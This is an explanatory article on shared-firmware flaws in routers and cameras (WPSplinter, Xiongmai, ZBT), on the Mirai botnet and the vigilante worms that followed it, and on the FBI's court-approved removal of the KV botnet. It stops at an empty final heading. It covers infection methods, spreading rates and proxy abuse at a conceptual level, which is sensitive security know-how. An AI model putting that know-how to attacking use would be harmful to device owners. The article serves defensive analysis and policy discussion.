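An attacker must be within Wi-Fi range to use WPSplinter, so it is a poor way to build a botnet but more useful against a particular home or office. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Broadcom Wi-Fi Flaw Lets Attackers in Range Run Code as Root* (2026) points out that Russian state hackers have broken into a target through nearby Wi-Fi, though Kaiser reported no real attacks using this flaw.

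### How many routers have the flaw

Kaiser's best estimates are for Belgium. He and a friend worked them out from the telecom regulator's data and what providers had said about their router models over the years.

| Provider | Subscribers | Estimated vulnerable routers |
|---|---|---|
| Proximus | 2,318,000 | 850,000 |
| VOO (older routers) | about 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Orange Belgium | about 547,000 | 210,000 |
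| Telenet | about 1,758,000 | unknown |

The total is 1.56 million, or about 30% of all these subscribers, even if Telenet has no vulnerable routers. Kaiser has only medium confidence in the numbers and hopes the providers will publish their own.

He puts the worldwide total at dozens of vendors, hundreds of products and millions of devices. His list of models includes equipment from Cisco, TP-Link, Netgear, Nokia, ZTE and Zyxel, some of which providers such as Movistar, KPN and Türk Telekom supply to their customers. TechSpot infers from the list that the total is in the low hundreds of millions. That estimate is much weaker because it depends on how many units of each model are still in use, which manufacturers rarely disclose. The Hacker News also notes that some of the listed models are unconfirmed.

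An earlier Broadcom flaw shows how inflated such numbers can become. Sophos' *‘Cable Haunt’ vulnerability exposes 200 million cable modem users* (2020) repeated an estimate of up to 200 million vulnerable cable modems in Europe alone. The European Union has about that many households, and most of them don't have cable internet.

### Who has fixed it, and where the fix stops

Kaiser listened to Wi-Fi networks in Paris, without connecting to them, to see which routers still used the vulnerable code. Lazzaroni reports that Orange's Livebox 5 and SFR's Box Plus still used it. Two newer routers, Orange's Livebox 6 and Bouygues Telecom's Bbox Wi-Fi 7, appeared to have a fix. The survey found no routers from Free, another large French provider, so it doesn't show whether they are safe.

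Sagemcom, a French manufacturer, made both the vulnerable Livebox 5 and the apparently fixed Bbox, so it seems to have had safer code while the Livebox 5 stayed vulnerable. Most likely, new models get the fix because their developers start from a newer SDK, and nobody rebuilds the firmware for old ones.

For the Proximus router that Kaiser attacked, also a Sagemcom product, a fix would have to pass through three companies:

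1. Broadcom has to supply working code. After its incomplete 2018 patch, it advised manufacturers to switch to hostapd, an open-source program for running Wi-Fi access points.
2. Sagemcom has to replace the old code with hostapd, then build and test new firmware. This is more work than applying a small patch, and the router is a model it has already sold.
3. Proximus has to test the firmware on its network and send it to subscribers.

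Providers usually update their own routers automatically, so the owner normally doesn't have to do anything. Installing the update, which often fails with routers bought in a shop, is easy here, but the fix doesn't reach Proximus.

Broadcom told Kaiser in July that a patch was available, but refused to show him the notice it had sent to manufacturers through its customer portal. TechSpot reports that Broadcom declined to request a CVE because it considers the code obsolete and outside its support period.

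Kaiser blames the missing CVE for the lack of patches, while some commenters on the web forum Hacker News blame router makers and providers for never updating. Kaiser's explanation is plausible for providers, which buy finished routers and are more likely to check public CVE lists than Broadcom's customer portal.

It can't be the whole explanation, though. Proximus asked for Kaiser's full report on July 29 and received it, but its routers were still vulnerable eleven weeks later. Orange Belgium never replied to him. Eleven weeks may be too short to replace a router's Wi-Fi software, but the case shows that a warning alone doesn't produce a quick fix.

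### Xiongmai: the whole device under other names

WPSplinter is a flaw in one component, whereas products from brands that buy from Hangzhou Xiongmai Technology share nearly everything. The Chinese manufacturer makes the circuit boards and firmware for security cameras and video recorders that other companies sell as their own.

In October 2016, the US security firm Flashpoint reported that Xiongmai's firmware contained the same fixed username and password in products from many brands. It found more than 500,000 apparently vulnerable devices on the internet. Choosing a good password protected only a device's web page, because the fixed password still worked through Telnet, which owners couldn't turn off from that page. Later that month, the Mirai botnet used devices like these to attack Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites.

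Days after the attack, Xiongmai said it would recall some older products sold in the US, mainly webcams, and send out a patch for devices made before April 2015. It mostly blamed owners who had not changed their default passwords, although Flashpoint had found that changing the password visible to owners made no difference.

A recall like this is hard to carry out. Xiongmai sells to brands, so it doesn't know who owns the finished cameras. Each brand would have to recognise its own products in Xiongmai's announcement and then contact its buyers, whom it may not know either if it sells through shops or online marketplaces. An owner who read about the recall in the news would look for the name Xiongmai on the camera and not find it. (The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will treat a brand that sells such a product under its own name as the manufacturer.)

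Two years later, the Austrian security firm SEC Consult examined XMEye, the cloud service that lets owners watch their Xiongmai cameras from a phone. The service was on by default and connected to the camera through Xiongmai's servers, so it worked even when a home router blocked incoming connections. SEC Consult found several weaknesses that were worse in combination:

- Each device had an ID that the owner entered in the app. Xiongmai calculated it from the device's MAC address, a hardware number that manufacturers usually assign in sequence, so an attacker could work out valid IDs.
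- The administrator account had no password by default, and the device didn't make the owner set one. There was also a second account that the manual didn't mention.
- The device accepted unsigned firmware, so someone who got in could replace the software and stay there.

SEC Consult tried a sample of possible IDs and estimated that at least nine million devices were online, about 18 times Flashpoint's count. The two firms looked for different flaws two years apart, but much of the gap probably comes from how they searched. Flashpoint could only find devices that were directly reachable from the internet, while SEC Consult could also find devices behind home routers, because the cloud service made those reachable too.

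SEC Consult first reported the problems in March 2018. When it published them seven months later, Xiongmai had still not fixed them, and SEC Consult advised people to stop using the devices.

Owners could follow that advice only if they knew that Xiongmai had made their device. SEC Consult listed more than 100 brands that had sold Xiongmai devices, but a brand name isn't conclusive because a brand may buy cameras from several manufacturers. SEC Consult also suggested checking whether the manual mentioned the XMEye app or whether an error page on the device's built-in website showed Xiongmai's name. Both checks work, but only someone who already suspects the camera would try them.

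### ZBT: a forgotten domain

Jacob Baines of the security firm VulnCheck traced routers made by ZBT, another Chinese manufacturer, and found something that looks less accidental. In *Chinese Implants in the Supply Chain* (2026), he describes buying a router on Amazon from a small company in New York. It was a ZBT model labeled Deep Orange, and a third company, MoreQuick, appears to have developed its firmware.

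The firmware contained two programs that VulnCheck calls "implants". One contacts ZBT's cloud servers and accepts commands from them. The other waits for commands from the internet and carries them out without requiring a password.

VulnCheck also found a domain name hidden in the firmware. The domain had been forgotten, so VulnCheck took it over and set up a server there. Hundreds of routers, almost all in China, immediately began contacting it. Anyone who had acquired the domain first could have gained control of those routers.

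In August 2026, VulnCheck scanned the internet for the program that waits for commands. Over four days it found 203 devices in 22 countries. The devices identified themselves as 16 models. Baines thinks there used to be many more devices, because the firmware on the Deep Orange router dates from 2019. Using regulatory filings, patents and archived web pages, VulnCheck linked ZBT hardware to brands in the US, Canada, Australia, the Philippines, Germany and Russia. Some of those brands may not have sold routers with these programs.

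Someone clearly included the second program deliberately, since the router's firewall has a rule that lets its traffic in from anywhere. It is less clear whether the programs were meant to spy on people or attack them, as the word "implant" suggests. A badly designed remote maintenance tool could look much the same, and letting the domain lapse is more typical of neglect than of a carefully run spying operation. The danger to the owner is similar either way, and the New York seller is unlikely to be able to write new firmware.

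### How researchers match firmware across brands

Researchers usually start by downloading the firmware from the vendor or copying it from the device's memory chip. They then unpack it and search for a distinctive feature of the vulnerable code, such as an unusual error message or a sequence of bytes. Kaiser has published WPSplinter search patterns for YARA, a common pattern-matching tool, and anyone can run them on firmware from any brand.

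A match with Kaiser's patterns shows that the code is present, but The Hacker News reports that patched devices can also match, so a match is only a reason to look more closely. The surest test is to try the exploit, as Tay and colleagues did on emulated routers and cameras, but this requires a working exploit and either the device or a good emulation of it.

Kaiser wrote a script that listens to a router's Wi-Fi signal and reports whether it looks vulnerable. The script is for routers whose firmware researchers can't get, which is common with routers from internet providers.

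Researchers can also identify devices over the internet by their replies to requests. In August 2021, the German firm IoT Inspector disclosed flaws in an SDK from Realtek, a Taiwanese chip maker. Many devices built on the SDK answered requests in a recognisable way and included their brand and model in the reply. IoT Inspector found 198 different replies, from at least 65 vendors. It assumed average sales of 5,000 units per product, which gives 990,000 devices. An assumed average of 50,000 would give 9.9 million from the same evidence.

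| Shared code | Brands | Estimated devices | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom's WPS code | Dozens | Millions, including 1.56 million in Belgium | For Belgium, subscriber numbers and router models |
| Xiongmai's firmware (2018) | More than 100 | At least 9 million | A sample of device IDs |
| ZBT's command program | Not counted | 203 | Direct replies to an internet scan |
| Realtek's SDK | At least 65 | About 1 million | 198 replies × an assumed 5,000 units each |

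The cases can't be ranked by size from these figures. The ZBT figure is the smallest partly because it is the only one not extrapolated to devices the researchers never reached.

### What a software bill of materials would add

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the components in a product, with their versions and suppliers. With an SBOM for each of its routers, Proximus could have searched the lists for Broadcom's WPS code on the day Kaiser's report arrived. Without them, it has to ask each manufacturer or examine the firmware itself.

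The list would need to be detailed. Proximus couldn't tell from an entry for "Broadcom SDK" whether a router uses the old WPS code or hostapd, which determines whether it is vulnerable. Automated SBOM checkers also tend to look up each component in databases of known flaws. WPSplinter has no CVE, so they would probably miss it, and someone would have to hear about the flaw another way and search for it by name.

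Even a one-line SBOM would have helped Xiongmai's customers, because they didn't know who made the firmware. But most owners will never open an SBOM. A public website where they could enter the model number and see the original manufacturer would help them more. Brands may resist this, because it would also show which competitors sell the same camera for less.

An SBOM would be least useful for ZBT, because the manufacturer normally writes it, and a company that hides a domain name in its firmware could also leave a program off the list. To check the list, someone would still have to buy the router and take the firmware apart, as VulnCheck did.

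Even an accurate SBOM doesn't repair routers, so for the older Broadcom models that can't switch to hostapd, a provider could use it only to list the ones to replace.

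## Mirai, and the worms released to stop it

The Mirai botnet, which attacked Dyn in October 2016, ran on cameras, video recorders and home routers, including products with Xiongmai's firmware. Its operators mostly used it for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with so much traffic that it can't serve its users. Mirai was also a worm, so infected devices searched for others to infect. Other people soon released worms that competed with Mirai for the same devices. Some of these locked intruders out, and one destroyed the devices.

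### How many devices Mirai infected

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) combined several kinds of evidence, including captured copies of Mirai, orders from its control servers and records from its victims. The researchers measured the botnet's size with a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million internet addresses with no ordinary devices behind them. Mirai looked for victims at random addresses, so infected devices kept contacting the telescope by chance. Its probes were easy to recognise because a number in each one that is normally random always matched the destination address.

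Between July 2016 and February 2017, the telescope received 116.2 billion of these probes from 55.4 million addresses. The address count overstates the botnet's size because devices' IP addresses change, so the researchers counted how many devices were scanning at the start of each hour.

Mirai appeared on August 1, 2016. It infected about 11,000 devices in ten minutes and 64,500 in 20 hours. It spread more slowly than older worms that infected PCs and servers. Mirai initially doubled about every 75 minutes, compared with 37 for Code Red and nine for Blaster. Through September it held between 200,000 and 300,000 devices. It briefly reached 600,000 at the end of November and had fallen to about 100,000 by late February 2017.

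Identifying the devices was harder. The researchers looked up infected addresses in Censys, a database of internet scans, but could identify a device from only 31.5% of the responses. Mirai shut down many of the services that would have revealed the model. Most of the identified devices were cameras, recorders and routers, and the most common makers were Dahua, Huawei, ZTE, Cisco, ZyXEL and MikroTik. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam together had 41.5% of the infections.

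### Why it worked, and why restarting didn't help

Mirai infected devices through Telnet, which many of them left open to the internet. It tried usernames and passwords set at the factory. The version its author later published had a list of 62 combinations, which was enough to take over hundreds of thousands of devices. At this stage Mirai didn't need a programming mistake in the firmware.

Mirai stayed in memory and deleted its own file, so restarting a device removed it. But the device still had the same password and open Telnet service, and the botnet was still scanning.

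The telescope data allows a rough estimate of how soon a restarted device would be infected again. Over about 212 days, 116.2 billion probes to 4.7 million addresses is about 24,700 per address, or one every 12 minutes. Mirai tried ten login combinations from its list on each visit, so it had roughly a one in six chance of trying the right one. At those rates, a restarted device would be reinfected after a little over an hour on average. The real time varied because the botnet's size changed and some later probes were looking for other weaknesses. Still, few owners would have noticed the problem and fixed it that quickly.

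An owner could sometimes prevent reinfection by changing the password. This didn't work on devices with a fixed Telnet password, such as Xiongmai's. Those needed new firmware, or something in front of them to block Telnet.

### The attacks on Krebs, OVH and Dyn

On September 21, 2016, Mirai attacked *Krebs on Security*, a blog by the journalist Brian Krebs, with 623 gigabits of traffic per second. That was 35 times the average for the 269 attacks on the site since 2012. Akamai, which was protecting the blog, gave the researchers a sample of 12,847 attacking addresses, and the telescope had received Mirai probes from 96.4% of them.

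The French hosting company OVH came under attack the same week. eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet* puts the traffic at nearly one terabit per second. Antonakakis and colleagues had no attack records from OVH, so they couldn't check the attack's source in the same way.

The Dyn attack on October 21 affected far more people, because many large websites depended on the company. Users had trouble reaching Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter, among other sites. Antonakakis and colleagues recorded 23 attack commands against Dyn in about six hours. Only 71% of the roughly 107,000 attacking addresses matched addresses seen sending Mirai's probes, so other infected machines may have taken part.

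Dyn may not have been the intended target. The Dyn addresses under attack all handled domain names for Sony's PlayStation network, and the same botnet was attacking Xbox and other gaming services that day. The attacker was probably trying to disrupt online games.

### What the release of the source code did

Mirai's author published its source code on a hacking forum on September 30, 2016, nine days after the attack on Krebs. Others could then run their own versions. The researchers found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure, which suggests many separate operators, though one person could have run several. The group behind the Dyn attack was different from the one that attacked Krebs and OVH, so Dyn was probably an early victim of the release.

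The new operators extended the password list and competed for devices. Between November and February, 48 new sets of usernames and passwords appeared in captured copies of Mirai. Mirai attacks targeted 47 of the 484 control servers that the researchers watched.

In late November, one variant began exploiting a flaw in the remote management service that internet providers use to configure their customers' routers, so it didn't need passwords. This caused the jump to 600,000 infections and an outage at the German provider Deutsche Telekom.

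Deutsche Telekom could also send its routers new firmware automatically, and it patched them soon after the attack. Antonakakis and colleagues think this best explains the fall in infections, which took a while, possibly because routers had to restart before the patch took effect. Several European providers that had suddenly joined the list of most infected networks had dropped back by December 10. Most of the cameras and recorders in Mirai's original population got no such automatic update.

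### Wifatch and Hajime: closing the open door

People had tried to secure other people's devices before Mirai. A researcher noticed Wifatch on a home router in November 2014, and SecurityWeek (2015) reported that it had infected tens of thousands of devices without doing anything malicious. According to Infosec Institute's *Vigilante Malware*, it removed other malware and then disabled Telnet. A group calling itself the White Team was responsible for it. The routers' owners didn't know it was there (Schick, 2015).

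Symantec, the security firm that analysed Wifatch, was unsure how to judge it and planned to keep monitoring it. Closing Telnet proves little about a worm's purpose, because Mirai also closed it, to keep rival malware out.

Hajime appeared in October 2016, days after the release of Mirai's code. Edwards and Profetis (2016), who discovered it, found that, like Mirai, it spread through factory passwords, but it had no central server. Infected devices passed instructions and new versions of the worm to one another, which made Hajime much harder to shut down.

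Herwig, Harvey and colleagues (2019) tracked Hajime from January to May 2018 in *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*. Each copy of Hajime created its own cryptographic key when it started, so the researchers could count keys instead of internet addresses. About 40,000 devices were usually active at once. After Hajime began exploiting a flaw in MikroTik routers, the number rose to more than 93,000 within about a day. It reached 95,746 in May, after Hajime added another exploit for two flaws disclosed only ten days earlier.

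By the time of the study, Hajime had not been used to attack anyone. When it infected a device, it blocked four of the network ports that worms like Mirai used to get in. In a message sent to the infected devices, its author claimed to be securing them.

Hajime also had a working update channel, which many of these devices lacked. Its author signed a list of current versions, the network delivered those versions, and a program on each device installed them. Nearly all the infected devices switched to a new version of the main program within about a day. These updates changed only the worm and left the vulnerable firmware as it was. The same channel could have delivered an attack program just as quickly.

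### BrickerBot: destroying the device

ICS-CERT's *BrickerBot Permanent Denial-of-Service Attack (Update A)*, a US government alert, warned of a different kind of worm in April 2017. BrickerBot used built-in passwords to log in to devices and damaged their software so badly that they stopped working. Silicon UK reports that in some cases even a factory reset couldn't restore them.

Someone using the name Janit0r claimed responsibility for BrickerBot. In interviews with Bleeping Computer, Janit0r called destruction a "plan B" for devices that couldn't be secured. Slashdot's *Developer of BrickerBot Malware Claims He Destroyed Over Two Million Devices* says the worm had 84 routines for trying to secure a device first.

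The totals all come from Janit0r, who claimed about 200,000 devices by January 2017, more than 2 million by late April and over 10 million by December. The last figure is from *Internet Chemotherapy* (2017), a farewell statement signed "Dr Cyborkian a.k.a. janit0r". It also claims more than a million cameras and recorders, mostly from Hikvision and Dahua, in a three-week campaign that began around mid-September.

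Nobody has confirmed these numbers, and outside reports give much smaller ones. For instance, Janit0r claimed a few hundred thousand modems at two Indian state telecom companies, BSNL and MTNL, in July 2017. Loeb (2017) describes over 60,000 internet outages there. Some outages probably went unreported, and Janit0r accused providers of blaming them on faulty updates, but this doesn't bring the total close to 10 million.

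F5, a network security company, replied in *BrickerBot Do Good Intentions Justify the Means* that it couldn't confirm the claims without more data. It also called 10 million devices "barely a blip" beside the 8.4 billion connected devices forecast for 2017. That comparison isn't very useful, because most of those devices were not open to this kind of attack. Ten million would be about 17 times as many devices as Mirai controlled at its peak.

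Janit0r published BrickerBot's code when he retired, and Slashdot's *Author of BrickerBot Malware Retires, Says He Bricked 10 Million IoT Devices* warned that criminals could reuse it. A similar worm, Silex, appeared in 2019 and disabled 2,000 devices within hours, according to a news report on Vulners, a vulnerability database. Silex's author reportedly wanted to stop amateur hackers from building botnets.

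| Worm | What it did | Reported size | Who supplied the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wifatch | Removed malware and closed Telnet | Tens of thousands | Security researchers |
| Hajime | Blocked four ports | About 40,000 at once, with a peak of 95,746 | Herwig and colleagues |
| BrickerBot | Tried to secure devices, or destroyed them | Over 10 million in 13 months | Its author |
| Silex | Wiped storage and settings | 2,000 in the first hours | A security researcher |

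*Hajime's figures are for devices active at one time, while those for BrickerBot and Silex are running totals.*

The largest recent case of mass bricking has no known motive. In October 2023, an attack destroyed more than 600,000 home routers belonging to customers of Windstream, a US provider with many rural subscribers. Security Boulevard's *'Pumpkin Eclipse'* (2024) says the attack hit almost half the users of Windstream's Kinetic broadband service, and the routers had to be thrown away. Täht (2024), in *600,000 routers bricked*, started a discussion of the case among network operators. One operator found it hard not to applaud, on the theory that someone had disabled dangerous routers because nobody would fix them, but another replied that this motive was an assumption.

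### Did the worms reduce attacks?

*Internet Chemotherapy* cites falling attack numbers as proof of success. According to the Akamai figures it quotes, attacks above 100 gigabits per second fell 89% from the first quarter of 2016 to the first quarter of 2017, and Akamai saw none in the second quarter of 2017.

These figures are weak evidence that BrickerBot worked. Mirai didn't exist in early 2016, so an 89% fall since then can't be due simply to removing Mirai. Deutsche Telekom had also patched its routers, Hajime was blocking ports, and Cloudflare, another company Janit0r cites, thought a change in its own policies might partly explain why it saw fewer attacks.

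Mirai's decline is a better test. Three telecom companies accounted for about 30% of the total fall in infections between September 21, 2016 and February 28, 2017. Infections at Telefónica Colombia fell by 98.5%. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that the operators took action. BrickerBot is unlikely to explain the declines at Telefónica Colombia and Claro in Brazil, another of the three, because by Janit0r's timeline its big campaign in Latin America began only in August 2017.

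BrickerBot may still have made a difference elsewhere. F5 noticed a lull in attacks on connected devices that summer and wondered whether vigilante worms were the cause, but it couldn't tell from its data. The lull didn't last, and by the end of the year a new Mirai variant called Satori was spreading quickly.

### The case for intervening

The best argument for these worms is that insecure devices mostly harm people other than their owners. Half of Mirai's targets were in the United States, while most of the infected devices were in South America and Asia. An infected camera usually keeps working, so its owner has little reason to spend time or money on it, and the maker has already been paid. If nobody responsible for the device will act, the people under attack are harmed, and they have no say in the matter either.

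The argument is roughly about pollution, and the Mirai data supports that part of it. It is harder to show that the devices couldn't be fixed, and BrickerBot's record on this is poor. Hikvision had released patches months before Janit0r began destroying its cameras. Sierra Tel, a small Californian provider whose modems failed in April 2017, repaired them by installing new software. Janit0r even wrote that providers could have solved 99% of problem cases by blocking outside access to the devices' control ports. That would have kept Mirai out and left the cameras and routers working.

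Janit0r's answer is that providers could have done this and didn't, which has some merit. Sierra Tel blocked the weakness only after its customers lost their connections, and *Internet Chemotherapy* says the attacks on Hikvision and Dahua products led many owners to install updates at last. Outages get more attention than warnings. But this is an argument for pressuring providers, and most of the people who lost internet access were customers who had never chosen the modem's settings.

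The argument is strongest for a device that has a fixed password, no possible update and a provider that refuses to block anything. Some devices surely fit that description, but a worm can't reliably identify them by scanning, because a scan doesn't show whether a patch exists or whether the provider is about to act.

### Consent and control

Wifatch and Hajime did much less damage, so consent arguably matters less in their case. Few owners used Telnet, and many would presumably have agreed to close it if asked.

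But besides closing ports, Hajime stayed on the device, used it to break into others and waited for new instructions. Radware's *Hajime IoT Botnet* notes that the worm's operator could add new functions quickly. Owners had to trust this stranger not to change their mind, sell the botnet or lose the signing key. Hajime displayed a message, but on the device's command line, where hardly any owner would look.

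A worm that closed the port, notified the owner and deleted itself would avoid most of these problems, but it would protect the device only until the next restart and would still have entered without permission.

### Repairs that disappear

Herwig and colleagues found that half of Hajime's keys lasted less than about six hours in March 2018. They suspected that devices were restarting and getting infected again, but couldn't confirm it. Each restart reopened the ports, and Hajime and its rivals competed again to infect the device.

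If two worms scan equally fast and can enter the same devices, the larger one usually reaches a device first. With 100,000 devices running Mirai and 40,000 running Hajime, Hajime would get there first about 29% of the time. The two counts are a year apart, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a temporary repair needs a very large botnet to sustain it.

In late March 2018, Hajime's author added a way for it to survive reboots, but the median life of a key rose only to 6.9 hours in April. A copy that restarts after a reboot creates a new key and looks like a new device, so this figure doesn't show that the change failed.

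Bricking avoids the race, but it isn't always permanent either. Loeb reports that modems in India were still vulnerable after a reset because it restored the factory password. F5 points out that an owner whose device is beyond repair may buy another that is just as insecure. Permanent protection needs a change to the firmware or the network, which the provider or vendor had failed to supply.

### People who depend on the device

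The attack behind Sierra Tel's outage was repairable, but customers lost telephone service as well as internet access, according to *US ISP Goes Down as Two Malware Families Go to War* (Dissent, 2017). A household without a mobile signal would have been unable to make emergency calls.

Sierra News Online's *No Personal Data Compromised In Sierra Tel Hack* describes customers queuing at the company's offices with their modems. Staff used up all 1,500 spares and tried to order 2,000 more, but the manufacturer initially offered only 100, for the following week. SC Media's *IoT malware turf war takes out innocent ISP provider* says the repairs took nearly two weeks. When thousands of modems of the same model fail together, replacements may run out.

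It isn't certain that BrickerBot caused Sierra Tel's outage. Janit0r said BrickerBot was active on the network at the time, but that other malware had just infected the modems too.

Janit0r didn't know who depended on the devices either. *Internet Chemotherapy* says that some login names on hacked cameras suggested airports and other important sites, and that Janit0r realised this only after attacking that type of camera on a large scale. It also links the August 2017 campaign to an outage in Venezuela, where a few million mobile phone users lost service. If that is right, most of the people affected didn't own an insecure device.

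### The law

Good intentions don't make releasing these worms legal. In the US, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to deliberately damage someone else's computer without authorization, and damage includes making it unavailable. The UK's Computer Misuse Act covers unauthorised access even without damage, so a worm that logs in just to close Telnet is still covered. F5 says that legal protections for security researchers don't extend to attacks on other people's equipment.

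Janit0r clearly thought the law was wrong, but a person acting in secret can't warn the owners, answer questions or pay for mistakes. Sierra Tel had nobody to bill for its losses. When the FBI later removed malware from home routers in court-approved operations, a judge and a named agency were responsible for them. *Internet Chemotherapy* itself suggests that governments might form a task force to disable the most dangerous devices.

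Secrecy can also lead people to blame the wrong party for an attack. Janit0r publicly took credit for the outages in India out of worry that people would blame China, since tensions between the two countries were high.

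## The KV botnet and Kimwolf: home devices used to relay traffic

Mirai's operators mostly used infected devices to flood websites with traffic. An infected device can also relay other people's traffic, which then seems to come from its owner's home. Chinese state hackers hid behind a few hundred old American routers in this way. Kimwolf, a criminal botnet, relayed traffic through about two million TV boxes and other devices, many of which were already unsafe when sold.

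### Why a home address is worth hiding behind

A website can see each visitor's IP address and infer from it the visitor's internet provider and rough location. A bank might block a login from a rented server, or from a country where it has no customers. The same login looks much less suspicious from a home connection in the customer's own city.

An attacker can get such an address by sending traffic through an infected device, which forwards it to the website and passes back the reply. Blocking the device's address is a poor defence, because it may lock out the household and the attacker can switch to another device. An attacker with many devices can also send only a few requests through each. Lumen, a US network company, explains in *Expanded JDY IoT and SOHO botnet enables rapid vulnerability exploitation* that this makes any particular address less likely to be put on a blocklist.

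Residential proxy services rent out home internet connections. Some customers have harmless reasons, such as checking how a website looks from another country, and some owners knowingly share their connection for money. But much of the traffic is harmful. In July 2026 the FBI seized the website of NetNut, a large proxy service. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that customers mostly used its connections for abuse, such as advertising fraud, account takeovers and bulk copying of websites. Google counted at least 316 clusters of attackers using NetNut in one week that June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* (2026).

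### Volt Typhoon's routers

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the US government says works for the Chinese state. It has broken into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations since mid-2021. Microsoft thought the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

The group hid its location with the KV botnet, which included hundreds of routers in American homes and small offices. The routers passed encrypted traffic to one another, and the hackers could pick one near their next target so their connection looked local. The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, which the FBI used to apply for a warrant, says the malware could also set up a direct encrypted link to any chosen router.

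KV was tiny compared with Mirai, averaging just over 100 infected devices a month according to Lumen's *KV-botnet*. Spying requires only a few devices in the right places, far fewer than a denial-of-service attack.

Nearly all the routers were Cisco and Netgear models past end of life. The FBI's affidavit says the hackers "likely" chose them for that reason. The Justice Department's January 2024 announcement, *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*, makes the same claim without "likely". The explanation is plausible, but neither published document names the flaw the hackers used or shows whether the vendors had ever released a fix for it.

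### What the court allowed the FBI to do

On December 6, 2023, a magistrate judge in Houston signed a warrant that let the FBI change settings on these routers without asking their owners. A US search warrant normally covers property in the judge's own district, but a rule for botnets lets one judge authorise remote searches if the damaged computers are in five or more districts. In 2013, the Justice Department had proposed changing the rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets*.

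To find the routers, the FBI sent out the botnet's own commands, which only infected devices would answer. The replies contained the addresses of each router and of the machines controlling it. For each infected Cisco or Netgear router in the US, the FBI could then:

- delete the malware
- take a further step to keep the malware from returning (the public version of the affidavit blacks out the method)
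- make any surviving copy communicate only with itself
- block traffic between the router and the rest of the botnet
- stop the program that gave the hackers their direct link

The FBI had 14 days to do this. The warrant didn't let it copy the contents of owners' files or traffic. The FBI promised not to install its own software, and it left any other malware on the routers alone. It had already tested the commands on every Cisco and Netgear model it had found in the botnet.

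The affidavit argues that the FBI may search the devices even though their owners had done nothing wrong. US courts have long allowed searches of innocent people's property when it contains evidence of a crime or was used to commit one. The FBI also asked to wait up to 60 days before notifying anyone, so that the hackers would not find out early. It planned to notify owners through their internet providers and a public announcement.

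Unlike BrickerBot's author, the FBI had to stay within limits set by a judge, and its changes could be undone, almost too easily, by restarting the router.

Like Mirai, the KV malware disappeared when a router restarted. A companion affidavit from the Justice Department shows that the FBI's protections disappeared too, leaving the router as vulnerable as it was before the operation. A power cut would have removed the protections, as would an owner following the common advice to restart a router now and then.

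The FBI probably accepted this because a permanent change would have been riskier for the owners and harder to justify to a judge. It also couldn't supply the missing security updates, so the Justice Department warned that the cleaned routers remained vulnerable and urged owners to replace them.

### Did the botnet return?

The hackers noticed almost at once and tried to rebuild. Lumen, which can see traffic crossing its network, watched them contact 3,045 devices between December 8 and 11. These included 2,158 Netgear ProSAFE firewalls, about a third of all those on the internet. Lumen calculated a reinfection rate of about 21% by counting the 630 devices that had contact with the hackers' server on more than one day. Repeated contact could also mean that a first attempt had failed, so the true rate may be lower.

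Lumen also stopped carrying traffic to the botnet's control servers, including new ones the hackers had set up. By the end of January 2024, Lumen saw no working control servers and judged this part of the botnet inactive. It's hard to tell how much the FBI contributed to this, because the two efforts overlapped.

A related group of infected devices, which Lumen calls JDY, did recover. JDY searches the internet for vulnerable systems that Chinese state hackers can attack later. It shrank from about 1,500 devices to about 650 in January 2024, probably because its operators were busy trying to rescue KV. In June 2026 Lumen found that it had grown back to more than 1,500.

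JDY used to consist entirely of two old Cisco models, the RV320 and RV325. It now also includes devices from Ubiquiti, DrayTek, Hikvision and Linksys, among others. Most of the addresses it scanned belonged to the US military and associated organisations. When someone disclosed a new flaw in Fortinet's security equipment, JDY immediately began scanning for more Fortinet devices, presumably to find them before their owners installed the patch.

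JDY's recovery shows that the hackers could still find plenty of routers and cameras to infect two and a half years after the FBI's clean-up. It doesn't prove that the clean-up failed, because the FBI doesn't seem to have cleaned JDY's devices.

### Anyproxy, 5socks and the warnings about old routers

Ordinary criminals target the same routers. In May 2025, US authorities seized the websites of Anyproxy and 5socks, which sold access to infected routers, and charged three Russians and a Kazakh with running them. 5socks advertised more than 7,000 proxies, and prosecutors believe the two services brought in over $46 million. Lumen's research team, which had tracked the botnet, described its aging devices in *Classic Rock* (2025).

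The FBI published a warning about end-of-life routers that same week. It listed 13 models, mostly Linksys routers from around 2010, that criminals were infecting through the routers' remote administration feature. The FBI advised owners to replace them, or at least to switch that feature off and restart the router. Switching it off is better than only restarting because the feature stays off afterward.

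SocksEscort was a service like Anyproxy and 5socks. The US and Europol shut it down in March 2026, after it had run for 16 years and used 360,000 infected routers and other devices, according to Tom's Hardware's *DOJ dismantles SocksEscort proxy network that ran for 16 years*.

The US government now requires federal civilian agencies to replace unsupported "edge devices" on their own networks. These are the routers, firewalls and similar equipment that sit between an organisation's network and the internet. Under BOD 26-02, a directive that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued in February 2026, agencies must list their edge devices and replace the unsupported ones within 12 to 18 months, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace End-of-Support Edge Devices Within 18 Months* (2026). The earliest replacement deadline is about February 2027,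 and the directive's deadlines as a whole run over 24 months, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices*.

CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026) defines a device as unsupported once its manufacturer no longer monitors it for defects or releases patches. By that definition, Cisco's RV340 was arguably unsupported years before its official end-of-support date.

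The routers in the KV botnet were in homes and private businesses, where the directive doesn't apply and CISA can only encourage people to follow it. The US bar on new foreign-made routers wouldn't have removed these routers either, since their owners already had them.

### From Aisuru to Kimwolf

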